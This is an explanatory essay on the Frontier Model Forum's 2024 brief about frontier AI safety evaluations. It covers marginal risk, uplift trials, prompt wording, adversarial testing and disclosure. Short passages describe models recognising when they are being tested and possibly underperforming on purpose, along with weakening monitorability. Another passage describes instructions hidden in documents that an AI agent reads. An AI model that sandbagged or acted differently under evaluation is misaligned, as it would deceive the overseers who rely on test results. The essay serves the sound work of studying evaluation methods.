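# The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 Issue Brief "Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations"

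## What the brief is and why the Forum wrote it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is a web page of about 1,400 words that makes six recommendations for testing the safety of the most advanced AI models. The Forum, a non-profit funded by large AI developers, published them to help people who run such tests and to contribute to the wider public debate. The recommendations are voluntary, and the Forum calls them "preliminary thinking".

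According to its *Publications* page, the Frontier Model Forum released the brief on 31 July 2024, the same day as another on security practices. The Forum had published only two issue briefs before then. One was about red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people or programs look for flaws as an adversary would. The other was about measuring the computing power used to train a model.

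### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, but definitions differ on how near it must be. When the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it in 2023, they defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, taken literally, excludes every model already on the market. The looser definition on the Forum's *Our mission* page covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, whether on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of dangerous capabilities. A model can therefore qualify even if it is less capable than a rival released a few months earlier. The Forum chose this broader definition so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

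Lawmakers have defined frontier models by a numerical threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the European Union's threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computers perform while training the model. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, ten times higher. The brief does not define the term and refers only to the most advanced "models and systems". A system is the product that people use, which combines a model with its filters, tools, instructions and other safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful output or use.

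A safety evaluation measures a capability or behaviour of a model or system that is relevant to the harm it could do. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot for instructions for making explosives, in many different wordings, and count how often it gives a usable answer. Companies also test how well their products perform for customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a follow-up from December 2024, distinguishes those commercial tests from safety evaluations.

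The title refers to "best practices", which need not be as exact as standards. A standard is exact enough for an outsider to check whether a company has met it. One of the brief's six recommendations begins with the word "consider", so a developer could comply by considering the matter and then doing nothing. The brief is neither exact in this sense nor legally binding. These are separate properties, since a company can adopt an exact standard voluntarily and a parliament can pass a vague duty into law.

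### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, published on Google's blog as *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies said that they wanted safety research to enable "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". They also wanted to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and to share knowledge with governments and academics. They planned to focus their early research largely on building a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. The brief that followed a year later is more modest than such a library, because it gives advice about tests but doesn't include any.

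Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. According to the Forum's announcement, both had to show that they were building towards frontier models or already deploying them, and that they had a record of working safety measures into development. Membership has not changed since. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director since October 2023, named the same six firms on 4 June 2026 in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026).

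The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions are fairly demanding on paper. According to its *Membership* page, a firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a release, and commit to help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

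Member firms fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through an operating board made up of their representatives. Its US tax category, 501(c)(6), is for trade associations and business leagues rather than charities. In 2023 the founders also announced that an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds would help guide strategy, but the Forum's current summary of its governance lists only the executive director and the operating board.

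The companies whose models the evaluations are meant to test fund and supervise the Forum, and they also supplied the expertise behind the brief. Their staff run evaluations on unreleased models and know from practice which evaluations go wrong, and few outsiders had comparable access in 2024. But the same staff have some reason to favour practices that their employers already follow or could easily adopt.

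### The stated reasons

The Forum says in the brief that responsible development of frontier AI depends on evaluating its safety, but that doing so is hard. Testers have to decide what to evaluate, how to do it and how to analyse the results, and the answers are "rarely straightforward". The science of measuring AI safety was "still relatively immature", so researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on. But researchers and practitioners had "started to align on some early best practices", and the Forum wanted to document them.

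There is little reason to doubt that the field was immature. Nearly five months later, the Forum still reported that evaluations for frontier models "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". This is in slight tension with the claim that practitioners were coming to agree, but they can both be true if the agreement was about general principles. The six practices are general, and few people would object to consulting experts or trying several wordings of a dangerous question. The disagreements were about how to carry out the principles.

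The Forum drew the practices from interviews and workshops with safety experts from its member firms. It did not publish how many people took part, who they were or where they disagreed, so readers cannot tell whether a given recommendation had everyone's support or was a compromise. The role of outsiders is also unclear. In the brief, the Forum promised only that the series would reflect views from the external research community "where possible". In a progress update of 29 August 2024, it described the series as the product of "internal and external" workshops and interviews. That description may refer to work then under way on later briefs.

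This brief was to be the first of that series, and the Forum said that later ones would go into more depth. The August update gives a better idea of the series' purpose. In it, the Forum wrote that evaluators have to make high-level decisions, such as how much testing is enough, whether to measure marginal or absolute risk, and how much of the methods and data a developer should disclose. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond what people could already do without it, and absolute risk is the whole risk that the system poses. The first brief discusses marginal risk and disclosure but leaves open how much testing is enough.

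### What else was happening in mid-2024

Governments and companies had made evaluations more urgent ten weeks before the brief appeared. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists all six members of the Forum among the signatories. The other ten include Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

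Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would identify and manage severe risks from its models. The frameworks were due before the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025. The commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are more specific than most voluntary pledges. A company has to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

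All of this depends on evaluations. For example, a threshold for help with biological weapons is of little use until someone can test whether a model has crossed it. The signatories also agreed to contribute to "emerging best practice" in assessing risk and to take it into account, and the Forum's brief describes such practice.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers that came out of the Seoul summit, and judged many of the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. On its scale, a company that adopted every leading practice in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

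The other event came on 26 July 2024, five days before the brief, when the US AI Safety Institute issued draft voluntary guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST presented the draft for public comment in its release *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

The Forum did not say that it wrote the brief in response to either event, and the brief mentions neither. Five days is also too short a time to hold interviews and workshops and write up the results. The Forum could have anticipated the American draft, because it had joined the institute's consortium in February and the draft came out on the 270th day after a presidential order on AI. At most, that would explain why the Forum published the brief when it did.

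The Seoul summit is the more likely influence. In the British press release, Meserole looked forward to working with others to "turn the commitments into practice", and the member firms had less than nine months to produce their frameworks. But the Forum's August update describes evaluations and safety frameworks as separate workstreams and connects only the frameworks with Seoul. A link between the summit and this brief remains a reasonable guess.

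Some observers had been sceptical of the Forum since its founding. In 2023 the news site Futurism described it as an attempt at industry self-regulation that was "mostly symbolic" for the time being, since no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. The same is true of the brief, which limits what the Forum could achieve but is not evidence of why it acted. One could also suspect that companies publish their own practices to keep regulators away. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and the August update described its aim as "to inform and educate, not to lobby". That policy only partly answers the suspicion, because the member firms lobby governments on their own account.

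### The six practices

The Forum sorts its recommendations into three groups and adds that they are not exhaustive.

Design and analysis:

- Draw on people with expert knowledge of the harm in question, both to design an evaluation and to interpret it.
- Evaluate the whole system as well as the model inside it.
- Consider measuring marginal risk, and choose between marginal and absolute risk according to the context.

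Implementation:

- Account for prompt sensitivity, the change in a model's answers or scores when the wording of a request changes but its meaning does not.
- Test how the model or system behaves in its intended use and also under deliberate attack.

Disclosure:

- Weigh the benefits of openness about an evaluation against its dangers, for instance by publishing some of the test questions and hiding the rest.

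The Forum promised that the full series would cover the design, implementation, interpretation and disclosure of evaluations. This first brief covers interpretation under design and analysis rather than in its own group of recommendations, mainly where the Forum asks for expert knowledge in reading the results. The six recommendations leave developers to decide how bad a score must be before it should hold back a release.

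## Deciding what to measure: expert knowledge, whole systems and added risk

A score can inform a release decision only if it measures something relevant to the harm. The Forum's recommendations on design and analysis cover which danger to test for, which version of the product to test, and what to compare the result with.

### Domain expertise

The Frontier Model Forum wants specialists to stay involved in an evaluation for as long as it is in use, and to help build safeguards. It reasons that a test depends on a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. If the threat model is wrong or vague, even an accurate test can measure the wrong thing.

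In biology, for example, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests frontier models. That score is better evidence of how well a model could advise a trained scientist than of how much it could help an untrained person make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that experts write such questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to do the work by hand. Advice to trained scientists is a different threat model and is harder to test with people. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a co-author of that study, argued that researchers should start piloting trials of AI's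 help to experts now.

The Forum advises evaluators to draw on a range of views when scientists disagree about a risk. Ideally, it says, a wide group of experts and stakeholders would openly discuss the pros and cons of the main design choices, including which baseline to use. A baseline is what people could already do without the AI system being tested. The Forum does not suggest how to settle disagreements that remain after the discussion, so in practice the developer decides.

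The advice is hardest to follow where no expert has direct experience of the risk. The Forum's June 2025 report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* described risks from autonomous AI behaviour, such as systems that rapidly improve themselves, as "entirely novel". Nobody has studied past cases of runaway self-improvement as virologists have studied past outbreaks. Evaluators can still consult computer security specialists and AI researchers, but they would be extrapolating from their own fields.

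One could also object that experts are poor judges even within their fields. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial that Hong and colleagues were running, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The 17 virologists did worst. Their median forecast was that 30 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40 per cent with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The median forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions across many topics, were 8 and 16 per cent.

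The groups were small and the differences between them noisy, so the ranking is only suggestive. The virologists mainly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner. They were not much worse than the superforecasters at guessing how far AI would help, since the gap between their two medians was 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8. This is a reason to ask virologists which steps matter and to use pilot studies to find out how many beginners can manage them.

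### Models and systems

Testing both the system and the model inside it is useful because safeguards and tools can make the two behave differently. For example, a model might answer a request about explosives that the system's filter would block before it reached the model. A system that gives its model a web browser may also be able to do things that the model could not do from memory. Testing both also shows how much the safeguards achieve.

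The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy distinguishes maximal capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations. In a maximal capability evaluation, testers look for the most harmful thing a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. They may use every available method, including fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and software that helps the model work through long tasks. The developer uses the result to decide what safeguards the model needs. In a safeguard evaluation, which takes place after the developer adds safeguards, testers mainly vary the wording of requests. They may look for ways around all the safeguards at once, or check whether the safeguards work in one field, such as biology. The Forum recommends repeating this evaluation when the developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

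The Forum claims in the brief that testing the overall system is "the most faithful way to evaluate the product's safety", because developers do not usually let the public use a model without its safeguards. This is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers. The claim is much weaker for models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public, because anyone with enough computing power can run such a model without those safeguards.

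*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see or moderate what they do. They can also fine-tune it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the copies, and restrictions on who may use them are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Theft has much the same effect, because a thief gets the weights without the filters on the company's servers and can train away the refusals.

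When a model's weights are open or stolen, testing the finished product can be the least realistic test. It is more useful to test the model without safeguards, after as much fine-tuning as the likely attacker could do. The Forum came close to this view in its taxonomy, where one example threat model is a thief who has the weights but little data or computing power for further training. Some closed models are also exposed. Kapoor and colleagues noted that companies that let customers fine-tune a model through their own service may also let them weaken its refusals. The recommendation to test models both with and without safeguards still holds.

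Testing only the model, with every safeguard switched off, does not show the worst case if the finished product includes tools that the tested model lacked. It also doesn't show the developer whether its safeguards work, which matters most when the model looks dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that in 2025 several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards. Whether release was justified therefore depended on how strong the evidence was that those safeguards worked.

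### Marginal and absolute risk

The Forum's remaining recommendation on design is to consider measuring marginal risk. In a trial, this comes down to a subtraction:

marginal risk = success rate with the AI system − success rate at baseline

The result is only one part of the added risk, which also depends on how many people try to cause the harm and how much damage each successful attempt does. Researchers estimate the difference with an uplift study, a trial that compares people who have an AI system with people who have only other resources.

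The Forum recommends measuring how much dangerous information a chatbot supplies beyond what a web search would. The brief gives the example of a request for instructions on making explosives, which a chatbot and a search engine may both answer accurately. The Forum makes an exception for cases such as bias, where it can matter more whether a system is biased at all than whether it is more biased than the alternatives. A job applicant rejected by a biased system is harmed even if a rival system would have rejected them too. Even so, the Forum says evaluators should not treat absolute risk as the default.

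Some harms fall between these examples. Bad medical advice, like instructions for explosives, is available without a chatbot, but the people it hurts were not looking for it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that such accidents probably increase with the number of users, so a second unsafe product hurts more people even if it is no worse than the first. Comparing products would be misleading for harms of this kind.

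The idea of marginal risk was already in circulation when the Forum wrote the brief. Kapoor and colleagues had used it five months earlier in the debate over open models, asking how much these add to the risk from closed models or from older technology such as web search. They proposed that any analysis of misuse should:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
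2. describe the risk that already exists;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the added risk;
5. consider how easily society could defend against it;
6. state its assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. The added risk varied a lot between harms. They judged it low for automated discovery of security flaws with the open models of early 2024, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Their reason for the second judgment was that open models could be adapted to depict a particular person and had safeguards that were easy to get around.

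*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a June 2024 paper, recommends stating added risk as an amount rather than a percentage increase, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks.

An invented example shows how the subtraction works and how little a small trial can establish. Suppose that 100 people attempt a task that stands in for part of a dangerous project. Of the 50 who have an AI system, 16 succeed (32 per cent). Of the 50 who have only web search, 10 succeed (20 per cent). The gain is 12 percentage points, but the 95 per cent margin of error is about 17 points either way:

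1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.17

The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 5-point loss to a 29-point gain, so the trial cannot rule out zero effect. Even reducing the margin of error to 12 points would take about twice as many people in each group.

Now suppose the comparison group may also use last year's AI system, and 15 of them (30 per cent) succeed. The measured gain falls to 2 percentage points. But 32 per cent of people with the new system still succeed, so the absolute risk has not changed.

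### A laboratory trial with novices

The trial that the virologists misjudged is the largest public uplift study of hands-on biology. Hong and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a research non-profit, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks with minimal instructions. Three of these, the core tasks, together simulated the work of making a virus, using harmless materials.

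Five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant. Because so few people succeeded, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The work proved much harder for novices than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested.

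Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports somewhat better results for AI on the separate tasks, with the AI group ahead on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. That difference was statistically significant only among participants who attended nearly every session, and the researchers did not adjust for having tested several outcomes. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On this evidence, mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help, and very large effects are unlikely.

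The AI models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so the trial came closer to measuring the models' capability than the safety of the products on sale. Hong and colleagues still warn against treating the result as a worst case, because better tools and more practised users could get more out of the same models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse.

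The Forum helped to pay for the trial, along with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced the funding in June 2025 and said that an "independent advisory board" would review the results before publication. Meserole, the Forum's director, sat on that board. Staff from all six member firms also helped with the study's design and operations. A finding of little uplift suits these companies, so the precautions against bias matter. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. These measures protect well against tampering with the results, but they do not make the trial independent of the industry.

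*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from 2026, reports a quite different result. AI helped novices a great deal, but they worked on written questions and programming tasks in biology rather than in a laboratory. The two findings are compatible if a beginner's main obstacle is a lack of practical skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and AI system. The models in Active Site's trial are now about eighteen months old. According to MATS's *Active Site*, a page for research fellowship applicants, the group expected data from a new study of novices in 2026.

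### When the baseline moves

In the invented example, letting the comparison group use last year's AI reduced the measured gain from 12 points to 2. If developers do this every year, the total risk can rise substantially without any one release looking dangerous. For example, if five models in a row each add 4 points to the success rate of the one before, the rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, but no developer reports a gain of more than 4 points.

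*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome and recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. The Forum acknowledged the problem in its 2025 report, calling it "risk creep". The problem is worse for open models because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, a company can't withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous, as it could a closed one, so the model stays available and becomes a permanent part of the baseline.

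Safety rules in other industries also use moving baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model often adds to the number in use. The transport rule also permits no increase in risk, while a developer that measures marginal risk may accept a small one.

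Developers can reasonably reply that restricting one product achieves little when an equally capable model is freely available, because a malicious user whom one company turns away can use the other model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for open models that merely match what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The Forum added that a permanently fixed baseline would put careful developers at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and would not reflect changes in the world unrelated to AI.

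The reply depends on conditions that Williams and colleagues spell out. The malicious user must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. The company also has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly, often from incomplete public information, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that the rival is just as dangerous. I think the reply justifies at most a decision about one product and gives no reason to stop measuring the total.

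The Forum's members had not agreed on a baseline by mid-2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments of risk before safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with the tools available at the time, including open models, and Meta asked whether a model enabled anything that existing tools, including rival models, did not. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than the rival.

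A trial could report both figures by using three groups, one with web search, one with last year's AI and one with the new system. In the invented example, the new system would show a gain of 12 points over web search and 2 points over last year's AI. The larger gain is much easier to measure. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 4,100 people in each group, so a developer that compares each model only with the previous one may be unable to detect the increases.

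## Running the tests and reporting them: wording, users, attackers and disclosure

The wording of a prompt, the text a user gives a model, can change the model's score on an evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task and suggests that software could generate the variations in bulk.

### Wording

The Forum illustrates prompt sensitivity with two questions, "How can I make an explosive device?" and "How do I make homemade fireworks?" These differ in meaning as well as wording, so they are a poor test of prompt sensitivity. Many people who ask about fireworks are hobbyists, and a model might reasonably give them legal and safety advice while refusing the other question. The pair can show whether a model detects that an innocent-sounding question leads to dangerous information. A better test of prompt sensitivity would compare "How can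 I make an explosive device?" with "What is the way to make an explosive device?" Someone also has to check that automatically generated variants keep the original prompt's meaning.

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, could shift the accuracy of one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, by as much as 76 percentage points. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from crude scoring methods, such as programs that marked correct answers wrong if they didn't match an exact form of words. They concluded that modern models cope with rewording better than researchers had believed.

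This is good news for benchmarks, but it may not hold for safety tests, because Hua and colleagues measured how often models answered correctly, while many safety tests measure how often a model refuses. A fairly steady average can also hide bad cases. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which even strong models did much worse on the least favourable wording, which was often hard to predict. The lesson about scoring also applies to safety tests, because a program that counts refusals by searching for "I can't help with that" will miss refusals worded differently.

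The Forum does not say how many wordings to try or how to combine the results. Suppose that a tester tries ten wordings of a dangerous request and the model fails to refuse each of them 2 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is 2 per cent. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is much higher:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

With 100 wordings, the chance would be about 87 per cent if each wording failed independently, which is a strong assumption. If the wordings always failed together, the chance would stay at 2 per cent. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between.

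The same 2 per cent average can also hide one weak spot. If the model always refuses nine of the wordings but answers the tenth 20 per cent of the time, someone who finds the tenth and tries it ten times has about an 89 per cent chance of getting an answer.

The average result is the right measure of harms that add up over many ordinary conversations. If a million people each ask a medical chatbot one question, a 2 per cent error rate means about 20,000 bad answers. The worst case matters more when one successful attack could do great damage and the attacker can keep trying. It is also the better measure in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a determined user will look for the prompt that draws the strongest performance from the model.

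Testers can never be sure they have found the worst case, because they cannot try every wording. Even for one wording, rare failures are hard to rule out. If 50 attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

### Other languages

Translating a request is another way to vary its wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026, covers multilingual testing for risks from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tests for these risks are mostly in English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. There is some evidence that models behave less safely in languages other than English. Researchers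 don't yet know whether the weakness is in the models, the filters around them or both, so the Forum recommends testing the two separately.

The Forum cites a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The safeguards against deliberate attack were consistently the weakest of those tested, especially outside English. The AI models that graded the answers disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A developer that relied on automatic grading could misjudge its safeguards in those languages.

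Translating a test into another language is not enough, because the same answer can be more dangerous in one country than in another. For example, advice that is of little use elsewhere may help an attacker in a country with few controls on biological materials. The Forum recommends building such local conditions into the test and finding out what a web search in the same language would supply. This applies its earlier advice on marginal risk to each language separately.

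The multilingual brief is clearer about reporting than the 2024 one. The Forum now advises developers to give results by language, type of harm and testing method, and to show where graders disagreed, instead of combining everything into one score. A reader could then see, for example, that a model with a good average was weak in Telugu. The Forum also suggests testing the most important languages in depth and the rest more lightly, but it wants broader coverage in tests of deliberate attack, since an attacker can choose any language. Following this advice will be expensive because evaluators need native speakers who are also experts in the relevant weapon or type of attack, and the Forum says such people are scarce.

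### Ordinary users and attackers

The Frontier Model Forum wants models tested under both intended use and deliberate attack, because each kind of test can reveal harms that the other misses. Testers who behave like ordinary customers will not discover what a model would do for someone determined to misuse it. Such attackers range from individuals with no expertise to well-funded groups.

Testers who only attack the product will miss harms that nobody intends. For example, a chatbot might give a wrong answer to a patient who asks in good faith about combining two medicines. Tests of ordinary use can also show whether the safeguards do harm, for instance by making the chatbot refuse to tell a worried parent which household chemicals are poisonous.

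The Forum notes that the two kinds of testing need different methods and expertise, but it does not say how strong an attacker the testers should imitate. A few contractors working for a day may learn a lot about what a curious teenager could do but very little about what a government could do. The threat model should therefore determine how much time, money and skill the testers have. A report that they "found no way through" is hard to interpret without those details.

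AI agents, which carry out tasks such as reading documents and web pages for a user, blur the distinction between ordinary use and attack. An outsider may hide instructions in a document that an innocent user asks an agent to read. The outsider is then attacking the system while the user is using it as the developer intended. Evaluators who test ordinary use and attacks separately could miss such cases.

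### When a model recognises a test

Both kinds of testing assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, an assumption the Forum does not discuss in the brief. That assumption has become much harder to make. In alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test in 96 per cent of cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported this figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026.

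A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and a model that recognises a test may behave no differently. Test results cannot easily show whether its behaviour changes. An evaluator could compare the cases in which the model raised the possibility with those in which it did not, but when the model raises it in 96 per cent of cases, a trial of 500 leaves only about 20 in which it did not. Those 20 may also be unusual in other ways.

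A model's recognition that it is being tested is most worrying in tests of how it chooses to act, such as whether it follows a safety rule when breaking the rule would help it finish a task. Recognition matters less in tests of knowledge, because a model that answers difficult virology questions correctly can do so whether or not it recognises the test. A low score is less conclusive, since a model could in principle do badly on purpose.

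Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, and developers can monitor how models behave after release, often by having one AI system review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. But AISI found that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, so developers cannot simply rely on it to catch what the tests miss.

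### Publishing some questions and hiding others

Outsiders can judge these weaknesses in a test only if they know how the developer ran it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that openness about data, methods and analysis makes an evaluation easier to reproduce. Independent experts can then judge whether the test measures what it should, and may agree on what the results imply. Secrecy can make it harder to agree that a safeguard is necessary.

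But the Forum also sees several dangers in disclosure, which it asked US officials to stress in their own guidance. A detailed report may be an information hazard, meaning that true information in it helps someone do harm. A dishonest developer that knows how a test works can train a model to pass it. Even an honest developer may accidentally collect published questions in its training data, and this contamination makes the score untrustworthy. There may also be legal limits; the Forum's multilingual brief gives the example of export controls, which can restrict who may handle the questions in a weapons test.

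The Forum's compromise is to publish only part of a test. Experts can inspect that part, and a model cannot have memorised the rest unless it has leaked.

If evaluators divide the questions at random, the two parts can also reveal contamination. Suppose that they write 400 questions, publish half and keep the other half secret. A model released a year later scores 80 per cent on the public half and 62 per cent on the hidden half. Because the division was random, the halves should be about equally hard, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points:

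1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.09

A gap of 18 points therefore suggests that the model was trained on the public questions or very similar ones. The method cannot show whether anyone meant to cheat. It can also miss a leak, because the scores will be close if only a few questions leaked or if the hidden half leaked too. Translated tests are especially vulnerable because most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones. A model may have been trained on the English original of a question that nobody has published in Hindi.

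Protecting against contamination conflicts to some extent with protecting against information hazards. Evaluators will want to publish the harmless questions and hide the dangerous ones, but then the split isn't random, and a difference between public and hidden scores may only mean that the dangerous questions are harder, not that there was contamination. One solution is to split the harmless questions randomly between public and hidden sets and keep all the dangerous ones in a separate hidden set.

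Outsiders still have to trust whoever holds the hidden questions. They cannot check that the questions are good, that the division was random, or that the holder scored the answers fairly and kept the questions out of training data. The Forum does not say who the holder should be. If it is the developer, the company with the most to gain from a good score can see the questions. An outside evaluator is better placed, but the questions still pass through the developer's computers if the evaluator runs the test there.

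### Who may see what

In March 2025 the Forum replaced the choice between public and hidden with three levels of access, at least for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes the following arrangement:

| Who may see it | What the Forum would usually share |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, who took part, main findings and limitations |
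| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and techniques used to improve the model's performance |
| Only those who need it to act, such as the developer or a security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private sets of questions |

The middle level is the main improvement on the 2024 compromise because it lets a few qualified outsiders examine a threat model that would be dangerous to publish. But the public still cannot see the full threat model, so it cannot judge whether the test fits the threat.

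For eight of the 18 kinds of information that the Forum lists, the level can also depend on what the test found. If a model has a serious weakness that others could exploit, for example, the Forum would not publish the model's name. Some of the experts it consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. When a model does have the ability, researchers might publish little more than the overall level of risk. This makes sense, because a claim that a model is harmless may be the whole case for releasing it. The drawback is that the public will know least about the most dangerous models.

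The experts also disagreed about whether to publish the techniques that testers use to get the best performance from a model. Many wanted to, but the Forum found too little consensus and kept the techniques at the middle level, though it allowed that a developer might publish rough figures such as the hours spent. This is a significant omission because a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard.

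*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, goes further. It sets out a reporting standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard is meant to fix reports that often leave out basic details. OpenAI, for example, had changed a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. A reader who did not know about such a change could not sensibly compare the score with earlier ones.

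STREAM is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Under it, a developer should state, among other things:

- which threat the test relates to, and what score would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability;
- how many questions there were and who or what graded the answers;
- which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active and how they tried to get the best performance;
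- the average or highest score, the uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how people performed on the same test, or why no such comparison was possible;
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

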